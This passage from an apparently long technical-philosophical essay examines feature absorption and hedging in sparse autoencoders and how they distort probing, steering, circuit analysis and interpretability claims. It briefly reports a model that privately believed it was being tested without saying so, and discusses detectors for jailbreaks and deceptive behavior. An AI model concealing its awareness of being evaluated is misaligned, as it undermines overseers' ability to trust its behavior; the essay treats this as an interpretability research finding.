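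Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight tasks on altered text, for example in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression there. Absorption would produce this result if the altered text contained cases that relied on different latents, but in some tasks the researchers found another cause, which was that the probes used irrelevant latents. One probe for the phrase "living room" used a latent for scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant of its eight latents raised its AUC on the altered text by 0.024. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) The same step raised AUC by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment, while a third task seemed to need all eight latents.

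The effects of the SAE settings are also ambiguous. A higher L0 improved the probes, as expected if a low L0 causes absorption and hedging, but it also preserves more information of every kind. Width made little difference, either because absorption and hedging don't matter much for these tasks or because wider SAEs have more absorption but less hedging, and the two changes offset each other. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on such tasks.

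Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 on a task closer to practical safety work, detecting harmful requests. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusals. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that the training data did not contain:

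| Classifier | Training data | New sources and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
| One SAE latent | poor fit | much worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE latents | good fit | distinctly worse than the linear probe |

The result for 20 latents matches the pattern in the city example, where a set of latents covers the training cases but not the new ones. However, a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did significantly worse than one trained on the original activations. Absorption can't explain that loss, because it moves information between latents without removing it from the reconstruction. Missing features can explain it, and so can hedging, since a single latent for two features doesn't preserve which of them was present. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe,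 which suggests that the original SAE lacked latents for some features of conversations.

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that such experiments don't test how well an SAE decomposes activations. He argued that even with a perfect SAE, a probe restricted to a few latents might generalize no better than an ordinary probe. The objection is fair for a concept like harmful intent, which the model may represent as a combination of many features. It is weaker for a concept that corresponds to one feature, because a perfect SAE would have a latent that fires exactly when the concept is present.

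### Steering

Researchers steer a model by adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations or by fixing the latent at a chosen value. Absorption should do little harm when the aim is to add a concept. The decoder direction of the general "US city" latent is still correct, and the "Detroit" latent adds both "Detroit" and "US city", which is fine because Detroit is a US city. Absorption makes it harder to remove a concept. Switching off the "US city" latent has no effect on "Detroit", where the latent is already inactive, and switching off the "Detroit" latent also removes the information that Detroit is a US city.

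Hedging changes the decoder direction, so it should also affect steering. With the direction (0.96, 0.29), steering with a strength of 10 adds 9.6 of the intended feature and 2.9 of the correlated one. Raising the strength increases both in proportion. If the second feature is anti-correlated, steering subtracts it even where it is absent, which leaves the activation with a negative amount of a feature that is never negative in normal use. Mixed latents might therefore push a model's activations in directions that never occurred in training, with unpredictable effects on its output. Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to make steering worse, but this remains a conjecture.

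The best-known comparison of steering methods comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. A language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. They also tested most of the methods as detectors of the same concepts. The table gives averages over the four layers:

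| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

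Difference in means is the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it. It beat SAE latents at both detection and steering. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but was worse for steering than the SAE latents, so a direction that detects a concept well may still steer poorly.

The detection column shows how much the choice of latent matters. Choosing latents with labeled examples, rather than by the published labels that a language model generates automatically, closed about nine tenths of the gap to the linear probe, leaving a difference of 0.023. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results at least partly to the automatic labels. These results don't show that absorption and hedging are harmless, because the detection test is easy. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, and since the test scores whole passages, a latent can miss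 one word and still fire on others.

Choosing latents by their detection performance did not improve steering. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) got much better results with a different procedure. It used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts by topic, and matched each tag to latents that fired on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag. It discarded rare tags and latents with little estimated effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each latent separately. On Gemma 2 9B, latents from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in the earlier comparison, but not as well as prompting.

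The main SAEs in this experiment had an L0 of only about 10, where both distortions should be common, yet SAEs with a higher L0 did not steer much better. This is the closest thing to a test of whether the distortions limit steering, and it suggests that they are not the main obstacle for well-chosen latents. The selection may have removed the most distorted latents, though, so the result is weak evidence about typical ones. Other properties matter too. Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* reports that a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behavior.

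### Circuits

A circuit is a graph that explains part of a model's computation. In circuits built from SAEs, the nodes are latents, and the edges show how they influence later latents and the output. Suppose a model uses the feature "US city" to decide that a price should be in dollars. With an ideal dictionary, this step needs one node and one edge. If the latents for 20 cities have absorbed the feature, the step needs 21 nodes, one for the "US city" latent and one for each of the 20 city latents, each with its own edge to the output.

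Absorption can multiply the edges in a circuit that spans several layers. If the dictionaries of two successive layers each have a general latent and 20 absorbing ones, a single connection between the layers could become as many as 21 × 21 = 441 edges. The number would be closer to 21 if latents for the same cities absorbed the feature in both layers.

The extra nodes can also lead to a wrong explanation. On a sentence about Detroit, the graph would show the "Detroit" latent causing the dollar sign. A researcher might conclude that the model had memorized a fact about Detroit, when it was applying a general rule about US cities.

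Averaging over many sentences doesn't solve this. If "Detroit" makes up 2% of the mentions and its latent has an effect of 1 when it fires, the latent's average effect is 0.02. A method that keeps nodes with an average effect above 0.05 would drop it, and the resulting circuit would fail on every sentence about Detroit.

Hedging can instead add false edges to a circuit graph. A simple estimate of the connection between two latents is the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction. If hedging gives the latent for the first feature a decoder direction of (0.96, 0.29), and the later latent responds only to the second feature, the estimate is 0.29. The graph then shows a connection from the first feature to the later latent that doesn't exist in the model.

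Apparently no one has published a count of the extra nodes or false edges that absorption and hedging add to circuits. The closest evidence is the ablation in which the latent for "short" accounted for almost all of the measured effect on the model's spelling of that word. This confirms that an absorbing latent can replace the general one in a computation, but the experiment covered only one step and one word.

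Circuits can still be useful when their latents are imperfect. Marks and coauthors used them to find gender-related latents in a classifier meant to identify people's professions. Removing these latents made the classifier rely less on gender, and the method needed no labeled data that separated gender from profession. Simply deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks concluded that the task was easier than expected and became less confident that the circuit method would succeed on harder ones.

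### A test with known features

Experiments on language models can't establish why SAE latents make poor classifiers, because nobody knows the models' true features. One possible explanation is that some concepts are not directions, in which case no SAE could represent them correctly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ruled this out in their synthetic benchmark by building every activation from known directions. The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and a feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbor averages about 0.15.

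The benchmark generates each activation in four steps:

1. Draw one random number per feature from a normal distribution, with correlations between the numbers. A feature is a candidate if its number exceeds a threshold that depends on how common the feature should be. For a feature with a probability of 5%, the threshold is 1.645.
2. Remove every child whose parent is absent. If several children of the same parent remain, keep one at random.
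3. Give each remaining feature a random strength. A child's strength also rises and falls with that of its parent.
4. Multiply each direction by its strength, add up the results and add a fixed offset.

The hierarchy has 128 trees. Each has a root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, which makes 10,880 features in total. The remaining 5,504 features have no parents or children. Before the adjustments for hierarchy, the probabilities range from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.

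Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents on 200 million activations each. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and used five random seeds per setting. The designs ranked as follows:

| Design | Reconstruction | Match with true features |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | poor | best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88 |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | intermediate | intermediate, and similar for both |
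| L1 | poor | poor |
| Matching pursuit | best | poor |

Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite their poor reconstruction, as in the tests on language models. The same ranking held with a deeper hierarchy of up to six levels below the root. When feature strengths varied widely, however, L1 SAEs matched the true directions best, though every design became worse at detecting when a feature was present, because weak features were hard to distinguish from the overlap of other features.

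Matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well partly by fitting that overlap. After they subtract the first few latents' contributions, the remaining activation contains small pieces of many features, and another latent can match it by chance. This would explain the earlier finding that more overlap improves their reconstruction but not their latents. The other designs, which have simpler encoders, reconstructed less well as the overlap increased.

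No SAE design came close to supervised probes. Logistic regression on the same activations, trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features, reached an average F1 of 0.974. The activations therefore contain nearly all the information a linear classifier needs to detect these features. Since SAEs perform worse even in this setting, nonlinear features are not needed to explain why they are poor classifiers, although such features could further reduce their performance in language models.

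The comparison is inexact because each probe had its own tuned threshold, while a latent counted as firing whenever its value was above zero. The probes also covered a fixed set of features, whereas the SAE scores depend on which feature each latent resembles most. The benchmark contains the conditions for absorption, hedging and overlap between features, and the experiments that varied these conditions one at a time don't show how much of the gap comes from each.

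The size of the gap also depends on the synthetic data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in another experiment.

### How far laboratories still rely on SAEs

After their results on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues made basic research on SAEs a lower priority at Google DeepMind, naming absorption as one of several flaws. In a discussion of the report with Marks, coauthor Neel Nanda also listed missing features, latents that combine several concepts, and low sensitivity. His other reasons for the decision were failures on practical tasks and the scarcity of convincing successes. The decision is therefore evidence about SAEs as a whole and does not show how much harm absorption or hedging does.

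Smith and colleagues still considered SAEs promising for investigating unexplained behavior, and they regarded matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging advance against absorption. Their classifiers based on latents had revealed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end, which they then removed. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could detect similar problems in data. In December 2025, the team described a wider shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving specific safety problems. That same month, Google DeepMind released the large Gemma Scope 2 collection of SAEs.

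Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) says that the team used to focus on fully explaining models by decomposing them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more attention to work that could improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words. The update attributes the change to several developments, including a growing need to investigate unwanted behavior and concern that models' written reasoning will become less informative.

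*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents an alternative to sparse dictionaries. The method trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The method has no fixed list of latents, so absorption in the strict sense can't occur. But its training also rewards reconstruction, and a description could still leave out a general concept that a more specific one implies.

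Anthropic's researchers also continue to develop SAEs. The June 2026 issue of their *Circuits Updates* calls SAEs "a valuable tool" and presents a version that uses averages over whole conversation turns. Researchers at the company Goodfire propose not using learned dictionaries. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that individual neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. Studying neurons directly would avoid both absorption and hedging, which arise when an SAE learns its dictionary, but it requires explaining neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

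## Whether these are harmless idealizations

Absorption and hedging make a dictionary partly false, but many good scientific models are partly false too. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles don't interact, and physicists still use it to explain how gases behave. Whether an SAE's errors are equally acceptable depends on what kind of errors they are and what the dictionary is for.

### Idealization, approximation and artifact

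*Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) describes idealization as intentionally introducing distortion into scientific theories. *Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2012) distinguishes approximations from idealizations, both of which Weisberg's description can cover. An approximation is an inexact description of a system. An idealization is a second system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first.

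Norton's example is a body falling from rest through a medium that resists it weakly. Its speed after time t is

v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k is a friction coefficient. The short formula v = gt is an approximation. It becomes an idealization when a physicist introduces a fictional body falling in a vacuum, for which the formula is exactly true. With g = 9.8 m/s² and k = 0.1 per second, the formula is 5% too high after one second and 58% too high after ten. A physicist can calculate these errors in advance and can reduce them. Adding the next term of the series cuts the error at one second to about 0.2%.

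An artifact is an unintended feature of a result that comes from the method rather than the thing under study, such as lens flare in a photograph.

SAEs rest on a deliberate idealization, the assumption that every activation is a sum of a few feature directions. Absorption and hedging, by contrast, are artifacts of training that researchers discovered afterwards. But their origin doesn't determine whether they do harm. A researcher who knows that a latent has gaps, and keeps it because the gaps don't matter for the task, is also using a deliberate idealization.

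Norton's distinction also separates two ways of using an SAE. The reconstruction x̂ is an approximation of the activation x. A researcher who treats the latents as the network's own concepts also introduces a fictional network built from those latents. Norton calls this step promotion and warns that it can fail even when the approximation is good.

### A test for harmlessness

*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* quotes the philosopher Michael Strevens for the standard view that idealized models distort only "explanatory irrelevancies". The ideal gas law fits this view. At low pressure and high temperature, interactions between particles hardly affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related, so ignoring them leaves the explanation intact.

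*SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 km but let nitrogen from farms travel much farther. The health institute that built the model later removed the limit because it shifted blame from highways to farms. Both models contain deliberate falsehoods, but the falsehood in the Dutch model changed the answer to the question people were using it to settle.

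Sullivan's subject is explainable AI, a family of methods that explain the decisions of opaque models, often by fitting a simpler model to them. Fleisher had argued in 2022 that such methods can be legitimate idealizations, because they simplify and pick out the factors that made a difference to a decision. Sullivan replies that aiming at a good idealization is not the same as achieving one, and proposes rules for checking. Two of them carry over to SAEs:

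- The map rule requires the explanation model to give the same output as the original model on every input. For an SAE, a researcher can replace the activations with their reconstructions and see whether the language model's output changes.
- The elimination rule requires the decision to stay the same after the removal of everything that the explanation treats as irrelevant. For an SAE, a researcher can ablate the latents that an explanation leaves out.

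Full absorption passes the map rule, since the reconstruction is exact, but fails the elimination rule. If an explanation of how a model spells "short" mentions only the "starts with S" latent, ablating the "short" latent should make no difference. In Gemma 2 2B, however, ablating the "short" latent affected the spelling far more than ablating any other latent did. Sullivan suggests that an idealization may need to satisfy both rules.

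These ideas give a test with three conditions. A falsehood in a model is harmless for a given purpose if

- the user knows where the model is false,
- the user can bound the error or correct it, and
- removing the falsehood would not change the answer that the user wants, to the precision that the user needs.

The condition about knowledge comes from Sullivan's observation that the gas law works partly because its users know enough physics to see where it idealizes. Without that knowledge, a user might still get the right answer, but would have no good reason to trust it. The reference to a purpose matters because, as Norton points out, a clay brick is a good stand-in for a wooden block when studying how it stacks but a bad one when studying how it floats.

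Philosophers disagree about parts of this test. Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that the standard account of correcting an idealization is itself too idealized, and they accept looser ways of connecting a model to more realistic ones. The test therefore requires only a bound or a correction, not a complete, error-free replacement.

*Models Don't Decompose That Way* raises the deeper objection that many idealizations distort factors that make a difference, and that scientists can't separate a model's false parts from the parts that explain. The paper defends such models because they let scientists use helpful mathematical techniques. The objection counts against a test that sorts a model's parts into relevant and irrelevant, but not against comparing the answers of two whole models. The defense also doesn't fit absorption very well, because the mathematics of an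 SAE works equally well without absorption. In the absorption proof, the reconstruction is exact for every value of δ.

Elgin (2022) defends false models in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, arguing that some regularities show up only under idealizing assumptions, because too much information hides them. Sparsity could be such an assumption, since a list of 50 latents is easier to read than 2,304 numbers. But absorption hides a regularity by splitting the single pattern "starts with S" across a general latent and a collection of latents for individual words.

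### The argument against absorption

The case that absorption fails the test has four premises:

1. Researchers use a latent through its label, and they read the label "starts with S" as meaning that the latent fires on all words that start with S and on no others.
2. Under absorption this is false for some words, and neither the label nor the latent's strongest examples show which ones.
3. Users can't bound or correct the error with the dictionary alone.
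4. The missing cases change the answers to questions that researchers ask, such as whether a text mentions a US city or how a model spells a word.

If all four are true, absorption is not a harmless idealization for those questions.

The second premise is the best supported. Latent 6510 looked like a clean detector until Chanin and colleagues compared it with a probe, and they describe the result as a "false sense of understanding". The ablation of the "short" latent also directly supports the fourth premise.

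Researchers can avoid the first premise by taking the label to mean only that a word starts with S whenever the latent fires. Absorption doesn't make this claim false, because it lowers recall without affecting precision. Researchers can therefore still use the latent to find words that start with S, but when it doesn't fire, they can't conclude that the word doesn't start with S.

The third premise is too strong. An absorption rate of 6% limits only the average error. The error is total on an absorbed word, so the rate is higher in a text where that word is common. A researcher could correct for absorption better by using the decoder direction of the parent's latent as a probe, regardless of whether the latent fires, because absorption leaves that direction unchanged. In the proof, the direction is d₁, and its dot product with the activation is 1 whenever the parent is present, with or without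 the child.

The remedy is exact only when the features are at right angles and the decoder direction is correct. Overlap between features adds noise to the dot product, and hedging tilts the decoder direction. Anyone who adopts the remedy also stops relying on the latent as a detector, and so concedes much of the argument.

Finding the absorbing latents is harder. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the "short" latent's similarity of 0.12 to the probe stands out. But the original absorption test counts latents with similarities as low as 0.025. More than a tenth of random directions would exceed that threshold, or roughly 1,800 in a dictionary of 16,000. Only ablation or labeled examples can separate the absorbing latents from the rest.

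The third premise should therefore be that users can't correct absorption unless they already suspect it and know which concept to check. With that change, the argument succeeds for anyone who treats an inactive latent as evidence that its concept is absent.

### "Only the label is false"

A defender of SAEs can reply that the error is in the label, not the dictionary. The dictionary reconstructs the activation just as well with absorption as without, and the training objective doesn't require any latent to represent "starts with S". A person added that label, and changing it to "starts with S, except 'short'" makes it true again.

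The falsehood does lie in the labels, but labels are the reason for training an SAE. The activation was already available as an exact list of numbers. The SAE is useful because people can say what its parts stand for, so a systematic error in the labels is an error in what the SAE is meant to provide. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, likewise argues that deceptive explanations can arise without intent, from technical limitations combined with human biases and organizational priorities.

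Correcting the labels also takes a lot of work, because someone has to find every absorbed word with labeled data. A latent with 60 absorbed words needs 60 exceptions in its label, and each of the 60 latents that absorb those words needs an addition such as "and starts with S". The corrected labels would be accurate but would lose the simplicity that justifies idealizing.

### "There are no true features to distort"

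Calling absorption or hedging a distortion assumes that a language model contains one correct set of features, which nobody has shown. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions the search for true features on these grounds. Feature splitting gives researchers coarser or finer units depending on their settings, with no principled way to choose between them, and the paper notes that biology rarely has a single correct level of analysis either. It recommends explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding often requires several models made for different aims. On this view, a dictionary with absorption might be one legitimate description among many.

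We can still test whether an idealization is harmless without assuming that true features exist, by comparing a latent with the use someone makes of it. If someone uses a latent to detect US cities and it misses Detroit, they will get wrong answers about Detroit, whatever the network's real components are. A pluralist would also count this as a failure, because a pluralist still expects each description to serve its own aim.

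The objection is stronger when the aim is to explain the network, because the ablation results can't fully rule out that the model stores "short" as a single direction that already includes the letter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, calls what SAEs recover candidate feature coordinates and recommends testing proposed variables by intervening on the model. This is a reasonable standard for absorption, which misrepresents the mechanism to the extent that a description with one general variable predicts the results of interventions better than one with many special variables.

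SAEs trained on synthetic data still show absorption, even though the true features are known exactly. Not having a list of true features therefore can't be what causes absorption in language models, though it does make absorption harder to measure there.

### "Absorption records a real hierarchy"

The word "short" always starts with S, so a latent that contains both directions represents the word accurately. An encyclopedia saves space in the same way by calling a dog a mammal without adding that it has a spine. Chanin and colleagues themselves suggest that researchers might let absorption happen and use it to recover hierarchies, since it leaves a recognizable mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder. They also cite work in which a second SAE, trained on the decoder directions of the first, split an "Einstein" latent into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

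The information may well be there, but it is hard to extract. Chanin and colleagues warn that an encoder and decoder can differ for other reasons. A latent whose direction is the sum of two others might also represent a compound like "red triangle", where neither part implies the other.

Absorption also removes the most natural sign of a hierarchy. Without absorption, the "starts with S" latent fires every time the "short" latent does. With full absorption, the two never fire together, so a researcher comparing their firings would conclude that the concepts exclude each other. Zhang, Lin and colleagues make the same point using sets. In a hierarchy, the inputs that activate the child's latent should be a subset of those that activate the parent's, and absorption is the part of the child concept that falls outside the parent's set. They note that keeping the sets nested can reduce sparsity,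 because both latents then have to fire.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) presents a protocol for evaluating hierarchies and applies it to SAEs trained on images. The latents generally provided a basis for sensible hierarchies, but absorption systematically made the hierarchies worse, both in its familiar all-or-nothing form and in a graded, "soft" form. This is some direct evidence that absorption is not a good record of hierarchy, since a good record should have made them better.

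Representing a hierarchy also doesn't require the parent latent to be inactive when a child latent is active. Muchane and colleagues based their architecture on evidence that a language model represents "dog" with one direction for whether the concept is present and a small separate space for the breeds. Their general latent stays active while another latent identifies the breed, so the hierarchy is still visible in the order the latents run.

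### Hedging as an approximation

Hedging fits Norton's idea of an approximation better than absorption does. A hedged decoder direction is an inexact description of a feature's direction, and a single angle measures how inexact it is. If the latent tilts by an angle θ toward a correlated feature, a researcher who steers with strength s adds s × sin θ of the wrong feature. That is about 10% of s at 6° and 45% at 27°. A researcher who knew that no latent in a dictionary tilted by more than 6° could decide, for each task, whether an error of up to about 10% was acceptable.

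The direction of the error matters as well as its size. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model uses gender when deciding that a person is a nurse, and the "nurse" latent tilts 6° toward "female" because the two concepts often occur together in text. A simple estimate of the connection from "nurse" to a later latent that responds only to "female" would be 0.10, even if the true connection were zero. The auditor could safely ignore this error when looking for connections above 0.3, but would report a false connection when looking for any at all. Random noise of the same size would do much less damage, since in a space of 2,304 dimensions hardly any of it would point toward "female".

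Nobody knows the angle between a hedged latent and the feature it is meant to represent in a language model. The hedging degree that Chanin and colleagues measured is an average over the whole dictionary, so it doesn't limit how much a particular latent can hedge or identify which features are mixed into it. Treating a hedged latent as its intended feature is therefore an approximation of unknown accuracy. If researchers could bound the error, the approximation would be harmless for many purposes. A bound on the average amount of absorption wouldn't be enough, because the latent would still miss some words completely.

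### No width removes both errors

A false model is easier to accept if it belongs to a series of increasingly accurate models. The ideal gas law becomes more accurate as the gas gets thinner, and v = gt becomes more accurate as air resistance gets weaker. For SAEs, the obvious series is one of increasing width, and one might hope that a wide enough dictionary has only negligible errors.

Under the standard objective, a parent and child feature are at risk of either hedging or absorption at every dictionary width. The parent's latent hedges if the dictionary has no latent for the child, and sparsity pressure favors absorption if it has a latent for each. This argument applies only to hierarchies. Features that are merely correlated can be learned correctly once each has its own latent and enough latents are allowed to fire, as the two-latent toy experiments showed.

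Extrapolating from the trend in hedging is also risky. Norton describes how limits can mislead with two shapes that start as a sphere of radius 1:

| Shape | Surface area ÷ volume as the length grows | The same ratio for the shape in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule, lengthened by a cylinder in the middle | approaches 2 | 2, for an infinite cylinder |
| Ellipsoid, stretched in one direction | approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36 | 2, for an infinite cylinder |

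Long capsules and long ellipsoids both approach the same infinite cylinder, but only the capsules resemble it in this respect. A property can therefore approach a value that the limiting object doesn't have.

Widening an SAE is more like stretching the ellipsoid. Dorrell showed that with unlimited latents, the optimal dictionary under an L1 penalty has one latent for every distinct direction in the data. Most of those directions combine several features, and the resulting dictionary reconstructs everything but contains no general concepts. The fall in hedging with width therefore doesn't establish that each latent is approaching a single feature.

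In the absorption proof, full absorption has the lowest loss at every positive value of the sparsity coefficient λ, however small, so absorption doesn't fade across a series of SAEs with weaker and weaker sparsity penalties. When λ is exactly zero, every amount of absorption has the same loss, so the loss doesn't favor the correct dictionary.

A different objective can change this. In the toy model of a weighted matryoshka SAE, the absorbed share was λ(1 + β)/(2β) and the child's component in the parent's decoder was βq/(1 + β − q), where β is the weight of the inner group and q is the share of the parent's cases that include the child. Both approach zero if β and λ shrink and λ shrinks much faster. For example, with q = 0.15, β = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, absorption is about 0.5% and the child's component is about 0.002. These formulas treat the two errors separately and assume no superposition,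 and such a weak penalty would probably fail to separate overlapping features in a language model. But they show that the argument from limits is a reason not to rely on width, rather than a proof that every sparse dictionary must have one error or the other.

### Verdicts for four purposes

Absorption and hedging are harmless when an SAE is used to summarize activations, and arguably they aren't errors. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes an SAE as a code that minimizes the average sum of its latent values while keeping the squared reconstruction error below a set limit. By this standard, absorption is an improvement because it lowers the sum without adding error, and hedging is an efficient use of too few latents. Users can also measure the total reconstruction error directly, so they know how good the summary is. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*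 (2026) adds a third quantity, the degree to which latents mix concepts, because a code can improve on the first two by getting worse on the third. This quantity matters only to users who want to interpret the latents.

Absorption and hedging are usually tolerable in a search for hypotheses. A latent that fires on most mentions of US cities is enough to suggest that a model represents US cities, and a researcher can test the idea with other methods. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues whose title recommends this approach, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. Hedging may waste some time by suggesting false connections. The serious mistake would be to treat a failed search as evidence that a concept is absent. If no latent for deception fires, the model may lack the concept, or more specific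 latents may have absorbed it.

Absorption fails the test most clearly when a latent is used for reliable detection. The user doesn't know which cases the latent misses and can't infer them from its label, yet those misses change the answer the user wants. Chanin and colleagues single out bias and deceptive behavior as cases where a user needs confidence that a latent tracks the whole concept. Checking the latent against labeled examples would restore that confidence for the kinds of cases the examples cover, but the same examples could train a linear probe, which usually works better. Hedging does less damage here if the threshold leaves enough room for the correlated feature, but more if the task is to tell the two features apart.

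When the goal is to explain a mechanism, these idealizations are harmless only in some cases. If a researcher traces one answer on one input and confirms by ablation that nothing important is missing, the explanation can be correct for that input, even when an absorbing latent plays the main role. The elimination rule allows this because, as Sullivan notes, it can hold for some decisions and fail for others. Generalizing to other inputs is a problem, because absorption can make a general rule look like a memorized fact. Hedging is acceptable when the connections in question are much stronger than the mixing could produce, but researchers can't yet check whether they are.

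### Realists and instrumentalists

A realist about features believes a network has definite components that a good method would find. An instrumentalist treats features as useful descriptions and makes no claim about what the network is made of.

Norton discusses a similar split over abandoned theories, using the example of caloric, the substance that scientists around 1800 used to explain heat. Antirealists say that the word referred to nothing and that the theory was at best an inexact description. Realists can say that the word referred to what we now call heat, in situations where heat and work don't convert into each other.

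A realist can treat an absorbed latent in the same way. Latent 6510 refers to the feature "starts with S", since its decoder direction is approximately right, but it fires reliably only on words that have no latent of their own. The realist should conclude that absorption is a real error in describing the network, that current dictionaries are evidence for features rather than a list of them, and that better training objectives are worth looking for. The realist also has to explain why SAEs trained on the same data learn different features (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). At most some of these SAEs' latents can correspond to the network's own components.

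An instrumentalist has no reason to call absorption false in itself and should judge each dictionary by its use. By that standard, absorption is acceptable in a compressed summary but not in a detector, and the realist agrees. They disagree about mechanisms. The realist holds that there is a fact about whether the model uses "US city" when it processes "Detroit", even if no experiment has settled it. The instrumentalist should prefer the description that predicts the effects of interventions with the fewest parts. If one general variable predicts them as well as 21 latents do, the instrumentalist has sufficient reason to reject the dictionary with absorption.
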